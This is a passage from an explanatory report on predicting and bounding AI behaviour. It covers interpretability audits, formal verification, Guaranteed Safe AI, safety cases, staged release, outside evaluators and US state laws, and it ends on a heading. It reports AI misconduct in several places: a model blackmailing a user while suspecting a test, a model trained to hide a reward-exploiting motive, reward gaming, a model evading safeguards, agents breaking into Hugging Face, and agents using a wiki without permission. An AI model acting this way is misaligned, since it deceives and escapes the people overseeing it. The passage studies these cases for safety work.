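The percentages themselves are much less reliable. With only 50 ordinary conversations, the true rate of flags in ordinary use could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 per cent, so a score just above 5 per cent proves little. Small errors also add up, because a transcript is flagged if any one of its 50 descriptions is. A judge that wrongly flagged one description in a thousand would wrongly flag about 5 per cent of transcripts. On the blackmail test the measure missed cases in which the model openly wrote that it suspected a test, because 50 tokens are a small sample of a reply thousands of tokens long. Fraser-Taliente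 and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare tests, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

These checks support the claim that the model represented the situation as a test, but they don't establish that it would have blackmailed Kyle if it hadn't. To find that out, the researchers would have to suppress the model's suspicion and see what it did, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5.

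### Audits of models with a planted fault

Researchers can measure how well a tool finds hidden problems by planting a problem in a model. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on invented documents about a study of "reward models", the programs that score answers during training. The documents listed 52 supposed preferences of these programs, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences and hide its reason for doing so. Four teams then looked for the hidden motive without knowing what it was. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which had no access to the weights or the training data, did not.

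The model also acted on the five preferences that its further training had left out. An auditor who had discovered the motive and read the invented study could have predicted this, but one who knew only the 47 habits would have had no particular reason to expect it. Designers hope that understanding a system will let them make such predictions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 and an AI agent as the auditor. The agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting errors in reward models. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could do this without seeing any training data, which the researchers had not reliably achieved with earlier tools. The autoencoder also helped agents that could search all the training data.

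Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in either case. They revealed separate features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the motive that connected them. An earlier study had succeeded when the autoencoder's training data included the invented documents, and failed when it didn't. A developer looking for an unknown motive can't count on having the right documents to train the autoencoder on.

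The natural language autoencoder had the advantage of starting as a copy of the altered model, so it may already have contained knowledge of the invented study. When agents could search only the early training data, which contained the study, a simple search worked well and the autoencoder added nothing. The autoencoder also did not significantly increase the number of habits the agents found.

The choice of layer mattered too. An autoencoder trained just before the middle of the network revealed the motive, but one trained two-thirds of the way through revealed only specific habits. The researchers knew from earlier work where to look, but auditors of a new model may not. A motive that arises by accident may also be harder to detect than one that researchers planted by training the model on many documents.

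### Complete understanding or useful partial knowledge

Many interpretability researchers once hoped to rule out deception by reverse-engineering a whole network, identifying all its parts and working out how they interact. Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, told Wiblin in an interview that this "hasn't really panned out" and that he saw no realistic way to understand enough of a model to give robust guarantees. Wiblin summarised Nanda's view of the most ambitious version as "probably dead".

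DeepMind's team announced its change of direction in December 2025. The researchers were disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, both their own and other people's. Smith and colleagues list several obstacles:

- Concepts may overlap within a layer and across layers.
- Sparse autoencoders leave large errors.
- When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which makes the result hard to interpret.
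- Agents draw words at random, use tools and take many turns, so there is much more to explain than a single calculation.

The team also saw new opportunities, because recent models show behaviour that matters for safety and that researchers can study directly. It now prefers problems with a measurable result, such as finding a planted motive or predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour, and it tries simple methods first. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, a difference calculated from one pair of prompts did better than sparse autoencoders, a method researchers had spent years on.

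Anthropic's team described a similar shift in December 2026. Lindsey writes that developers increasingly need interpretability to explain misaligned behaviour, to catch it both in training and in use as models' written reasoning becomes less informative, and to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment. His team has struggled to explain a model's mechanisms fully, but is making progress in translating activations into text. Anthropic now uses such tools to monitor deployed models, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence. They are still some way from meeting Amodei's hope of reliably detecting most problems by 2027.

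Some researchers think this gives up too much. One reader of DeepMind's announcement argued that scientists can rarely say in advance how an important discovery will be useful, and asked others to imagine Newton or Darwin having to justify their work by its results within ten years. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that if researchers always compare their tools with simpler methods, the work that survives will be whatever scores well rather than whatever leads to understanding. Another reader replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. DeepMind's experience supports that reply, since its researchers learned little about sparse autoencoders during the months they spent improving reconstruction scores, and much more once they tried to use the autoencoders.

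Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the early examples that convinced them networks mix concepts arbitrarily. The best-known example is a unit in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, his explanation is that the unit responds to a V shape common to both. Cammarata also reports that ordinary design improvements, without changes to the model's size or training data, made 99 to 100 per cent of the units in an image model's last layer easy to interpret. He thinks researchers can now understand most units even in models with trillions of weights.

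The same article reports two sceptical replies. Christopher Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch. Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, though there is no agreed way to calculate such a percentage. Even if Cammarata is right about single units, researchers still have to work out how the units combine, which is a large part of the problem. Engineers knew what every transistor in the old games processor did, but that knowledge alone would not have told them what *Donkey Kong* would do next.

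Nanda gives interpretability an important but limited role. He imagines developers catching a model inserting a serious security flaw into the code that monitors it. The model may have been confused, and people may not respond properly unless somebody can show what happened and why. Researchers could show this by examining the model's internals and testing each explanation experimentally, but showing that a model contains no deception at all is much harder.

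A calculation shows why finding nothing is weaker evidence than finding something. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden harmful motive, and that a tool detects 60 per cent of such motives but also raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of harmless models. If it raises an alarm, the chance of a harmful motive rises from 10 to 57 per cent:

$$\frac{0.1\times0.6}{0.1\times0.6+0.9\times0.05}\approx 0.57.$$

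If the tool finds nothing, the chance that the model has such a motive falls only to about 4.5 per cent. Researchers can follow up an alarm with more experiments, but a negative result gives them no particular lead. They would also have to measure the 60 per cent detection rate on models with planted motives. If the tool detected only 20 per cent of motives that arose naturally, finding nothing would reduce the chance only to 8.6 per cent.

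### Judging a claim in a release report

Suppose the shop's supplier announces an upgrade and says in its release report that it examined the model's internals and found no intention to deceive customers. The shop cannot repeat the work, but it can ask how the supplier reached that conclusion.

A buyer should find out whether anyone tested the tool's readings causally. If the supplier has identified a pattern that it associates with deceiving customers, strengthening that pattern should produce more false claims and weakening it should produce fewer. The supplier should also report what happened when it added a random pattern of the same size, because almost any large enough disturbance can change what a model writes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues included this comparison in an experiment with a model that had been giving even numbers to earn a reward, although the user had asked for odd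 ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of the reward led the model to give more odd numbers than random changes did. A buyer also needs details such as their report that the original behaviour was fragile and didn't appear through Anthropic's public interface.

The supplier's report should state how much of the model's computation the tool examined, for example 50 tokens in each of 200 conversations, at one layer. Natural language autoencoders write about 500 tokens for each activation, so researchers can't practically describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Even a reconstruction that explains 70 per cent of the variance in an agent's activations may miss a pattern that determines whether the agent lies, because such a pattern can account for a tiny share of that variance.

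The supplier should also explain what it would have seen if the tool had missed something. For a probe, the supplier can report the share of known false claims that the probe failed to flag, ideally in conversations unlike those in its training data. If a method that turns activations into text misses something, its output might look the same as it would for a harmless model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a behaviour secretly trained into it. The supplier could plant such a trigger in a copy of the refund agent, give the copy to auditors who don't know the trigger, and publish how often they find it.

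The most convincing evidence would be a prediction written down before the test. If the supplier believes the agent invents payments because it copies the usual ending of a conversation, the supplier can predict how often the agent will make these false claims when the customer asks in an unusual format, then run those conversations and publish the predicted and actual rates.

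## Building systems whose behaviour can be proved or bounded

So far, the shop and its supplier have tried to predict what an existing refund agent will do. They could instead build a system that is easier to predict. They might use a model simple enough for people to read, prove that the system stays within certain limits, or let it work only in conditions they understand. Each option sacrifices some accuracy or usefulness, or takes more effort.

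### Models that people can read

Many companies use an opaque model and add a second model to explain its decisions. If the explanation matches the opaque model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong about one decision in ten, and nobody knows which one. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that wherever mistakes can do serious harm, companies should instead use a readable model, such as a short list of if-then rules, which needs no separate explanation.

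Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 facts about each person. A learning algorithm called CORELS found three rules, based on age and past crimes, that predict arrests just as accurately. Short rules also leave less room for clerical error. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, the chance of at least one mistake in a form with 130 entries is

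$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73.$$

Neither model is very accurate. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS was right about 65 per cent of the time. Anyone can work out what the three-rule model will predict for a new defendant, but this doesn't make the defendant's behaviour any less uncertain.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. She finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on carefully prepared data made up of meaningful facts, such as age or blood pressure. In a project she worked on to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the models helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it led the team to errors in the data.

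Readable models are harder to build for pictures and text, because a single pixel or letter means little by itself. Rudin accepts that deep learning performs much better in computer vision, though she thinks designers can make those networks somewhat readable without losing accuracy. Nobody has a readable model that can hold a conversation as well as a large language model. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a tutorial Rudin co-wrote, advises people making high-stakes decisions to always aim for a readable model as accurate as the opaque one.

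The shop can divide the work between a language model, which reads messages and writes replies, and a readable rule, which approves a refund only if the order records show a purchase of up to $200 within the last thirty days. The customer who writes on day 34 then gets no automatic refund, however the language model interprets her message. But the rule can't take into account that her kettle arrived late, so staff have to handle her case.

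### Tracking ranges through a network

When only a neural network can do the job, engineers can sometimes still prove limits on its output. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it rules out only a method that works for every program. By calculating with ranges of values, engineers can cover infinitely many inputs at once, while a test covers only one.

Suppose one unit in a network computes max(0, 2*x* − *y*), where *x* is between 0.4 and 0.6 and *y* is between 0.1 and 0.3. Then 2*x* is between 0.8 and 1.2. The lowest result comes from subtracting the largest *y* from the smallest 2*x*, and the highest from doing the opposite:

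$$0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5 \;\le\; 2x - y \;\le\; 1.2 - 0.1 = 1.1.$$

Both limits are positive, so taking the maximum with zero changes nothing, and the output must lie in [0.5, 1.1]. A verification tool does this for every unit in a layer, then uses the results as the input ranges for the next layer.

The ranges tend to become too wide as the layers add up. Suppose a second unit computes max(0, *x* + *y*), which lies in [0.5, 0.9], and the next layer subtracts it from the first. Using only the two ranges, the difference lies between 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 and 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6. But the difference is really

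$$(2x - y) - (x + y) = x - 2y,$$

which lies between −0.2 and 0.4. To reach 0.6, *x* would have to be 0.6 in one unit and 0.4 in the other at the same time. The ranges don't record that both units depend on the same *x*. The next layer then starts from a range that is already too wide.

This output never exceeds 0.5, but the upper limit of 0.6 is too loose to prove it. Engineers who need that proof can split the range of *x* in two. The same method then gives an upper limit of 0.4 for *x* between 0.4 and 0.5, and an upper limit of 0.5 for *x* between 0.5 and 0.6.

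Splitting works well with a few inputs, but a small colour photograph contains 3,072 numbers, and halving the range of each would create $2^{3072}$ cases. The best tools therefore carry formulas such as 2*x* − *y* from layer to layer instead of just ranges. They also split on the units, handling the case where a unit's sum is above zero separately from the case where it is below. This can still take far too long if many units have sums that could be on either side of zero.

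### What verification tools can handle

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the required property in 1,982 cases and found an input that violated it in the other 1,182.

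The networks included aircraft collision-avoidance systems with 13,000 weights and an image classifier with 138 million. The classifier's size is a little misleading, because some questions about it allowed only one pixel to change. The transformers in one set of problems had at most 76,000 weights, and the researchers who supplied them had deliberately made them shallow and narrow. Kimi-K3, the office agent, has 2.8 trillion weights, more than 30 million times as many as the largest of those transformers.

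Networks that are easier to verify are often less accurate. One network in the competition, trained to resist small changes to its input, correctly labelled 83.5 per cent of test photographs in ten categories. For 66.0 per cent of the photographs, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Ordinary networks correctly label well over 90 per cent of these photographs, but there is no such proof for their labels.

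The property is also narrow. It guarantees that tiny changes to a particular photograph won't change its label, but not that the network will label a new photograph correctly.

The competition's language problems have a similar limit. In one set, a language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 weights classifies them, for instance by whether the speaker is asking if they are talking to a machine. The researchers who supplied the problems drew a box around the numbers for several rewordings of each sentence. The tool tries to prove that the network classifies everything in the box the same way. The proof doesn't cover the language model, which might turn a new rewording into numbers outside the box.

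Verification tools contain bugs too. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, and one from α,β-CROWN. Some tools also don't account for rounding in computer arithmetic. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Proving that a label is stable falls far short of proving that a system is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious kind of proof, about a system's effects on the world. The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a reliable upper limit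 on the chance that it won't.

For a self-driving car, the world model would include how tyres grip the road and how other drivers might move. The specification might forbid collisions above a certain speed. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't provide comparable assurance.

One objection to the verifier is that modern networks are far too large to check. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, says that even a model with a few billion weights is vastly bigger than anything verification tools can usefully handle. The competition results support him. But the proposal doesn't always require verifying the weights. An opaque model could suggest a plan or write a program, and the verifier could check that instead. This works if the output is precise, such as a delivery schedule, but little can be proved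 about a sympathetic reply to an angry customer.

Hatfield-Dodds's objection to the world model is harder to answer. He says such a model only moves the problem, since somebody still has to show that it matches reality. His example is a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove that each sequence is harmless to people, which he thinks would take something like a thousand years of progress in biology. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of rules, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues' own example of a medical diagnosis system includes "a model of the human body" in its world model.

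They reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. It can also include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee covering *n* steps should hold in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

This is a fair reply, but the formula also shows how accurate the model must be. With an error rate of one in a thousand per step, the guarantee for a thousand steps falls to 37 per cent, and a car that makes ten decisions a second takes that many steps in less than two minutes.

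AI developers also use the term "world model" for networks that learn to predict what will happen next. Zou (2026) warns in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that such predictions aren't enough for a safety argument. Engineers have to know what would happen if conditions changed, and a network may have learned only which things usually occur together. In records of human driving, for example, fog may look less dangerous than it is because drivers slow down in it.

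People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a range of things a person might do and proving safety for all of them, without predicting which one the person will choose. This is sound, but it can make a system useless. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h. If pedestrians might step out at any moment, the car could guarantee not to hit them only by driving slower than that whenever someone was standing at the kerb less than 12 metres ahead. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could describe human psychology this way, or specify that an AI must not exploit it.

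Writing the specification is difficult because it requires stating human values precisely. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it. Forbidding advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. A simpler substitute, such as a list of banned topics, may fail if a capable system searches for ways round it.

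Progress since 2024 has been in narrower areas. Dalrymple led a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, to demonstrate the approach on physical systems. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI models had improved so fast that the programme no longer needed to train its own. The programme later cancelled its next round of work on physical systems and turned to computer security. According to its web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme was founded partly on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but events had falsified this. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, adds that countries had become less likely to agree soon on a system of mathematical gatekeepers for powerful AI.

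The change of plan doesn't refute the idea, but no general-purpose agent yet has a guarantee of this kind.

### What cheaper proofs change

Proving that software is correct used to take a lot of skilled work. The original proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, covered about 8,700 lines of code and took around 20 person-years. The effort was worthwhile for some uses. Ammann notes that verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard.

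AI can now do much of this work, and nobody has to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a correct checker will reject a false one whether the error is deliberate or accidental. Finding a proof may take a huge search, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a program of a few hundred lines can check one. *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (Dina, 2026) describes a London company whose AI tool searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules.

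AI can also write the verification tools. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak used Claude to build one called vibecheck in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, close behind α,β-CROWN, and Ladner and colleagues recorded no wrong answers from it.

When proofs take less work, it becomes more practical to replace a network with ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example, a network that had learned to add. An automated process turned what it had learned into a Python program, and a proof in the verification language Dafny showed that the program adds any numbers correctly. The proof depends on an agreed definition of correct addition, and nobody can write a similar definition of treating an upset customer fairly.

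A valid proof of the wrong statement can be dangerous because it looks reassuring. For example, a proof that the shop's payment software never sends a refund above $200 doesn't stop a fraudster from collecting many smaller refunds. The shop should have specified a limit on each customer's total, though enforcing that limit depends on recognising when two accounts belong to the same person. Ammann expects people's trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, and wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases.

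Software security will probably benefit first. One reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* thinks most of the larger plan is too immature to help soon, but defends its use in software security. A programmer can specify that a program never reads another customer's file without defining harm. Guaranteeing this would protect the shop's customers from some failures of its agent, though not from being misled by it.

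### Restricting where a system works

Engineers can also make a system more predictable by limiting the conditions in which it operates. An airliner's flight manual sets limits on speed, weight, altitude and crosswind. Engineers who work on self-driving cars call the permitted conditions the operational design domain. When Mercedes-Benz introduced its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022, the car would drive itself only on suitable stretches of motorway, in heavy traffic and at up to 60 km/h.

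Such limits make test results more useful, because the tests need to represent only the permitted conditions. But the system must also detect when it is leaving those conditions and have a safe way to respond. In Zou's example, a car validated on the assumption of good visibility has to detect when visibility is getting worse and assess how this affects safety. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitors that check such assumptions during the journey, with a simpler backup system that can take over when an assumption fails.

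A human can't always be the backup for an AI system. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, point out that an emergency braking system has to act faster than a driver can. They also describe the difficulty of an "open context", an environment too varied for anyone to specify the right behaviour in every situation. Even a road is an open context, since almost any object may fall onto it from a lorry.

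The problem is much worse for a general-purpose model. Speed and visibility can be measured, but no comparable measurement shows which conversations a model can handle safely. A developer could add a filter that rejects unsuitable requests, but the filter would usually be another neural network, which a carefully worded message might fool. People also buy such a model because it can do things nobody planned for, so every restriction that makes it more predictable removes some of its value.

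Designers can restrict what the model can do more easily than what people can ask it. The shop can't list every message its customers might write, but it can give the agent only two tools, one that looks up the current customer's orders and one that requests a refund. An agent without access to other customers' records can't leak them, whatever anyone types. Adding a gift-card tool would change the permitted conditions, so the shop should test the agent again before allowing it.

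### Choosing for three systems

A braking controller is a good candidate for proof. Rueß and Burton define a set *S* of safe states and require that braking which starts in *S* keeps the car in *S*. For a stationary obstacle, the car is in a safe state if the distance *d* to the obstacle satisfies

$$d > vt + \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where *v* is its speed, *t* the delay before the brakes work and *a* the deceleration. At 72 km/h, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 29 metres. On a wet road that allows only 5, it needs 44. Engineers can prove that simple control software brakes in time under these assumptions. They can't prove that a camera will recognise every obstacle, so they need restricted conditions, several kinds of sensor and extensive testing for that part. They also have to limit false alarms, since braking hard for nothing on a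 motorway can cause a crash.

The best type of model for a medical classifier depends on the data. If the classifier predicts risk from age, blood pressure and test results, designers should start with a readable model, so that a doctor can see which facts it ignores and allow for them. If it looks for tumours in scans, a neural network may find so many more than a readable model that rejecting it would harm patients. It is useful to prove that tiny changes in brightness don't affect the diagnosis, but nobody can write a formula for what a tumour looks like, so designers can't prove that the diagnosis is correct. They should rely mainly on clinical trials, and limit the classifier to the types of scanner and patient that the trials included.

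A general agent is too complex to understand by reading it, and nobody can specify everything it should do. Its designers should therefore prove properties of the software around it, such as the code that limits its payments and controls its access to files, and give it as few tools as the job allows. When the agent writes code for a precisely defined purpose, they can also require a proof that the code meets its specification. These measures can limit the damage but won't make the agent honest or sensible, so designers still have to estimate from tests how it will behave within those limits.

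## Deciding on release and checking the forecasts afterwards

Restricting an agent's tools limits the damage it can do, but some failures will remain, and somebody has to decide whether they are few enough. When the shop's supplier considers releasing an upgraded model, it can go through seven steps:

1. Name the harms the model might do.
2. Write down a forecast rate for each harm, with its error range.
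3. Set the rate that would stop the release, preferably before the test results arrive, when nobody knows which figure would be convenient.
4. Assemble a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for a stated use.
5. Release the model in stages.
6. Compare what happens with the forecasts.
7. Revise the forecasts, the methods behind them and, if necessary, the decision.

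*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which borrows from aviation and nuclear power, recommends doing risk management before the final training run, when it is less of a burden. A developer that waits until the model is finished has already paid to train it, so it has a stronger motive to find the risk acceptable.

### From a rate to a decision

Suppose the supplier replays old conversations and forecasts that the new model will misbehave in a certain way in 2 of every 100,000 conversations. If people have 50 million conversations a day with it, the supplier should expect

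$$50{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{2}{100{,}000} = 1{,}000$$

events a day. If the forecast could be wrong by a factor of five either way, the range is 200 to 5,000. A fivefold margin is generous compared with the median error in OpenAI's published forecasts, a factor of 1.5. But an error as large as the one for calculator hacking would mean 21,000 events a day.

Whether 1,000 events a day is acceptable depends on what each one does:

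| Harm | Forecast per day | Range | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretending to have searched the web, on a minor question | 1,000 misled users | 200 to 5,000 | Release, and fix it in the next version |
| Paying a wrongful refund of $50 | $50,000 | $10,000 to $250,000 | Release if the shops accept the cost, with limits on payments |
| Advice that seriously injures one in 1,000 of those who receive it | 1 injury | 0.2 to 5 | Hold back until something else blocks the advice |
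| Essential help for someone building a weapon that could kill thousands | 1,000 people helped | 200 to 5,000 | Don't release, even if the rate were a thousand times lower |

To set a stopping rate, the supplier can work backwards from the harm it is willing to tolerate. If *H* is the most harm it will accept in a year, *N* the number of conversations in a year and *s* the average harm from one event, the highest acceptable rate is

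$$r = \frac{H}{Ns}.$$

Suppose it will accept one serious injury a year from bad advice. With 18.25 billion conversations a year and 0.001 injuries per event, *r* is about one in 18 million. The forecast rate is 365 times *r*, so a separate filter would have to block more than 99.7 per cent of the dangerous advice, or about 99.95 per cent if the true rate is at the top of the range.

The supplier also couldn't show that it had met this limit by replaying conversations, because the limit is about 90 times lower than the rarest rate OpenAI expects that method to measure. For severe harms, the evidence has to come from methods for estimating rare failures, or from a safeguard that works regardless of what the model writes.

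Refusing to release a model can also cause harm. If the model already in use gives dangerous advice in 4 of every 100,000 conversations, keeping it instead of the upgrade doubles the number of injuries. The supplier should therefore compare the new model with what people would otherwise use. But this comparison can't justify releasing a model that adds a weapon risk the old one doesn't have, and the old model's dangerous advice is also a reason to fix or withdraw it.

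### The structure of a safety case

A safety case has a claim, an argument for it, evidence for each step of the argument, and a list of doubts with an answer to each. Here is a small one for the refund agent, in which the shop has 10,000 conversations a month and forecasts 30 wrongful refunds, with a range of 10 to 90:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Wrongful refunds will cost the shop less than $20,000 a month |
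| Argument | At most 90 wrongful refunds, at no more than $200 each, come to $18,000 |
| Evidence | Replayed conversations, the accuracy of earlier forecasts, and a proof that the payment software enforces the limit |
| Doubt | One fraudster might collect many refunds |
| Answer | The payment software limits each customer's monthly total, but someone with several accounts could still get round it |
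| Doubt | Customers may behave differently once they know an agent is answering |
| Answer | The shop will start with a tenth of its customers and compare |

The doubts are the most useful part of the case for a reader who has to judge it. In this example, the answer about fraud is incomplete, so the shop should either limit total refunds per day or make a weaker claim.

The wording of the claim matters too. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic argued that its summer 2025 models did not pose a significant risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The argument did not cover catastrophes in which deliberate misuse by people plays a central part, or milder faults such as flattery, so it was not an assurance that the models were safe in general.

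OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power. Bloomfield and Rushby demand near-complete understanding of safety-critical components, a standard that frontier AI is still far from meeting.

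In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described layered safeguards for three stages: research, staff use, and public release. According to the Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the company may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust a model's alignment to prevent harm. Isolation offers less protection once staff use the model, because the model can then reach the internet and the company's own code.

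Most of the people who judge the evidence work for the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of the company's leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The framework forbids releasing a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". At the "Critical" level, the same condition applies during development. Because "sufficiently" is not a numerical threshold, two honest reviewers could read the same evidence and disagree about whether to release the model.

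The capability levels do have one advantage over failure rates, because the developer can act on them before anything has gone wrong. This makes them suitable for harms too severe to wait for and count. OpenAI suspected that its model Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and then ran more tests. *Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI concluded on 1 September 2026 that Astra did reach that level and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

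### Releasing in stages and keeping score

Suppose the supplier gives the new model to 1 per cent of users, who have 500,000 conversations a day with it. The forecast of 2 events per 100,000 conversations then means 10 events a day. If the forecast is right, the daily count will very rarely exceed 20, and if the true rate is five times higher, it will very rarely fall below 30. One day's count is nearly always enough to tell the two rates apart. If the higher rate is the true one, the supplier has caused about 50 events that day instead of the 5,000 a full release would have caused.

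This works only for common failures. At a rate of one in 18 million, the same users would produce one event about every 36 days, so a month with no events would show very little. Early users may also differ from later ones, particularly if they are the developer's own staff.

Staged use helped OpenAI with the long-running model that some of its staff tried before July 2026. OpenAI paused access, added a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of single actions, and then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and reviewers judged the missed ones to be minor. OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later no serious evasion of the safeguards had come to light.

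To learn from a release, the supplier has to keep its original forecasts and check their calibration, which is how closely the predicted rates match the observed ones. If it publishes ranges meant to contain the outcome nine times out of ten, about 18 of every 20 outcomes should fall inside them. If only 12 do, the ranges are too narrow, and the supplier should widen the next set even if its forecasts were accurate on average.

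It should also count attempts that its safeguards blocked. If the forecast was 1,000 events a day and a filter blocked 900 of them, the 100 that users experienced don't show that the forecast was ten times too high.

A list of forecasts can't reveal harms that nobody put on it. To look for these, a model can study how users respond, as Sheahan (2026) describes in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*. A customer who writes "that isn't what you told me yesterday" may be reporting a failure the shop has no category for. The method will miss failures that users don't notice, such as false claims they believe.

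### What outside evaluators can see

Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had transcripts from about 1,300 agents, mostly from a single week. Access has widened since then: for its own incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, and both sides can extend it.

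In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff access like that of employees, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access. In November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

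These evaluators can now check much more than the final text of a safety case. They could also keep a copy of the developer's forecasts from before a release, so that nobody can change them later. But redactions can still remove what matters most to readers, as they did in METR's October assessment of the pace of Anthropic's research.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law does not require them to get permission to release a new frontier model, but when they release one they must publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators. Afterwards, they must report any critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law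 also protects employees who report dangers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the same time. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

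The force of such laws depends heavily on what companies put in their own frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined twelve of these documents against 65 criteria to find out what each commits its company to do. If a company promises only to consider a risk, it can do so and still release the model, and an auditor checking whether it followed its framework would find no violation.

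Reporting deadlines also do little about incidents that nobody has discovered. California's definition of a critical incident is narrow, covering mostly deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. An agent that takes public statistics without permission may not qualify.

Many of the failures of 2026 happened in training or testing, before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act, mainly covers models it has released. It also covers internal use in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.

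Companies largely decide for themselves what to disclose beyond this. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had spent about two months using a nearly abandoned German programming wiki for their own purposes. Two members of Congress had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said the company had refused to answer.

### The incidents of 2026 as a test of foresight

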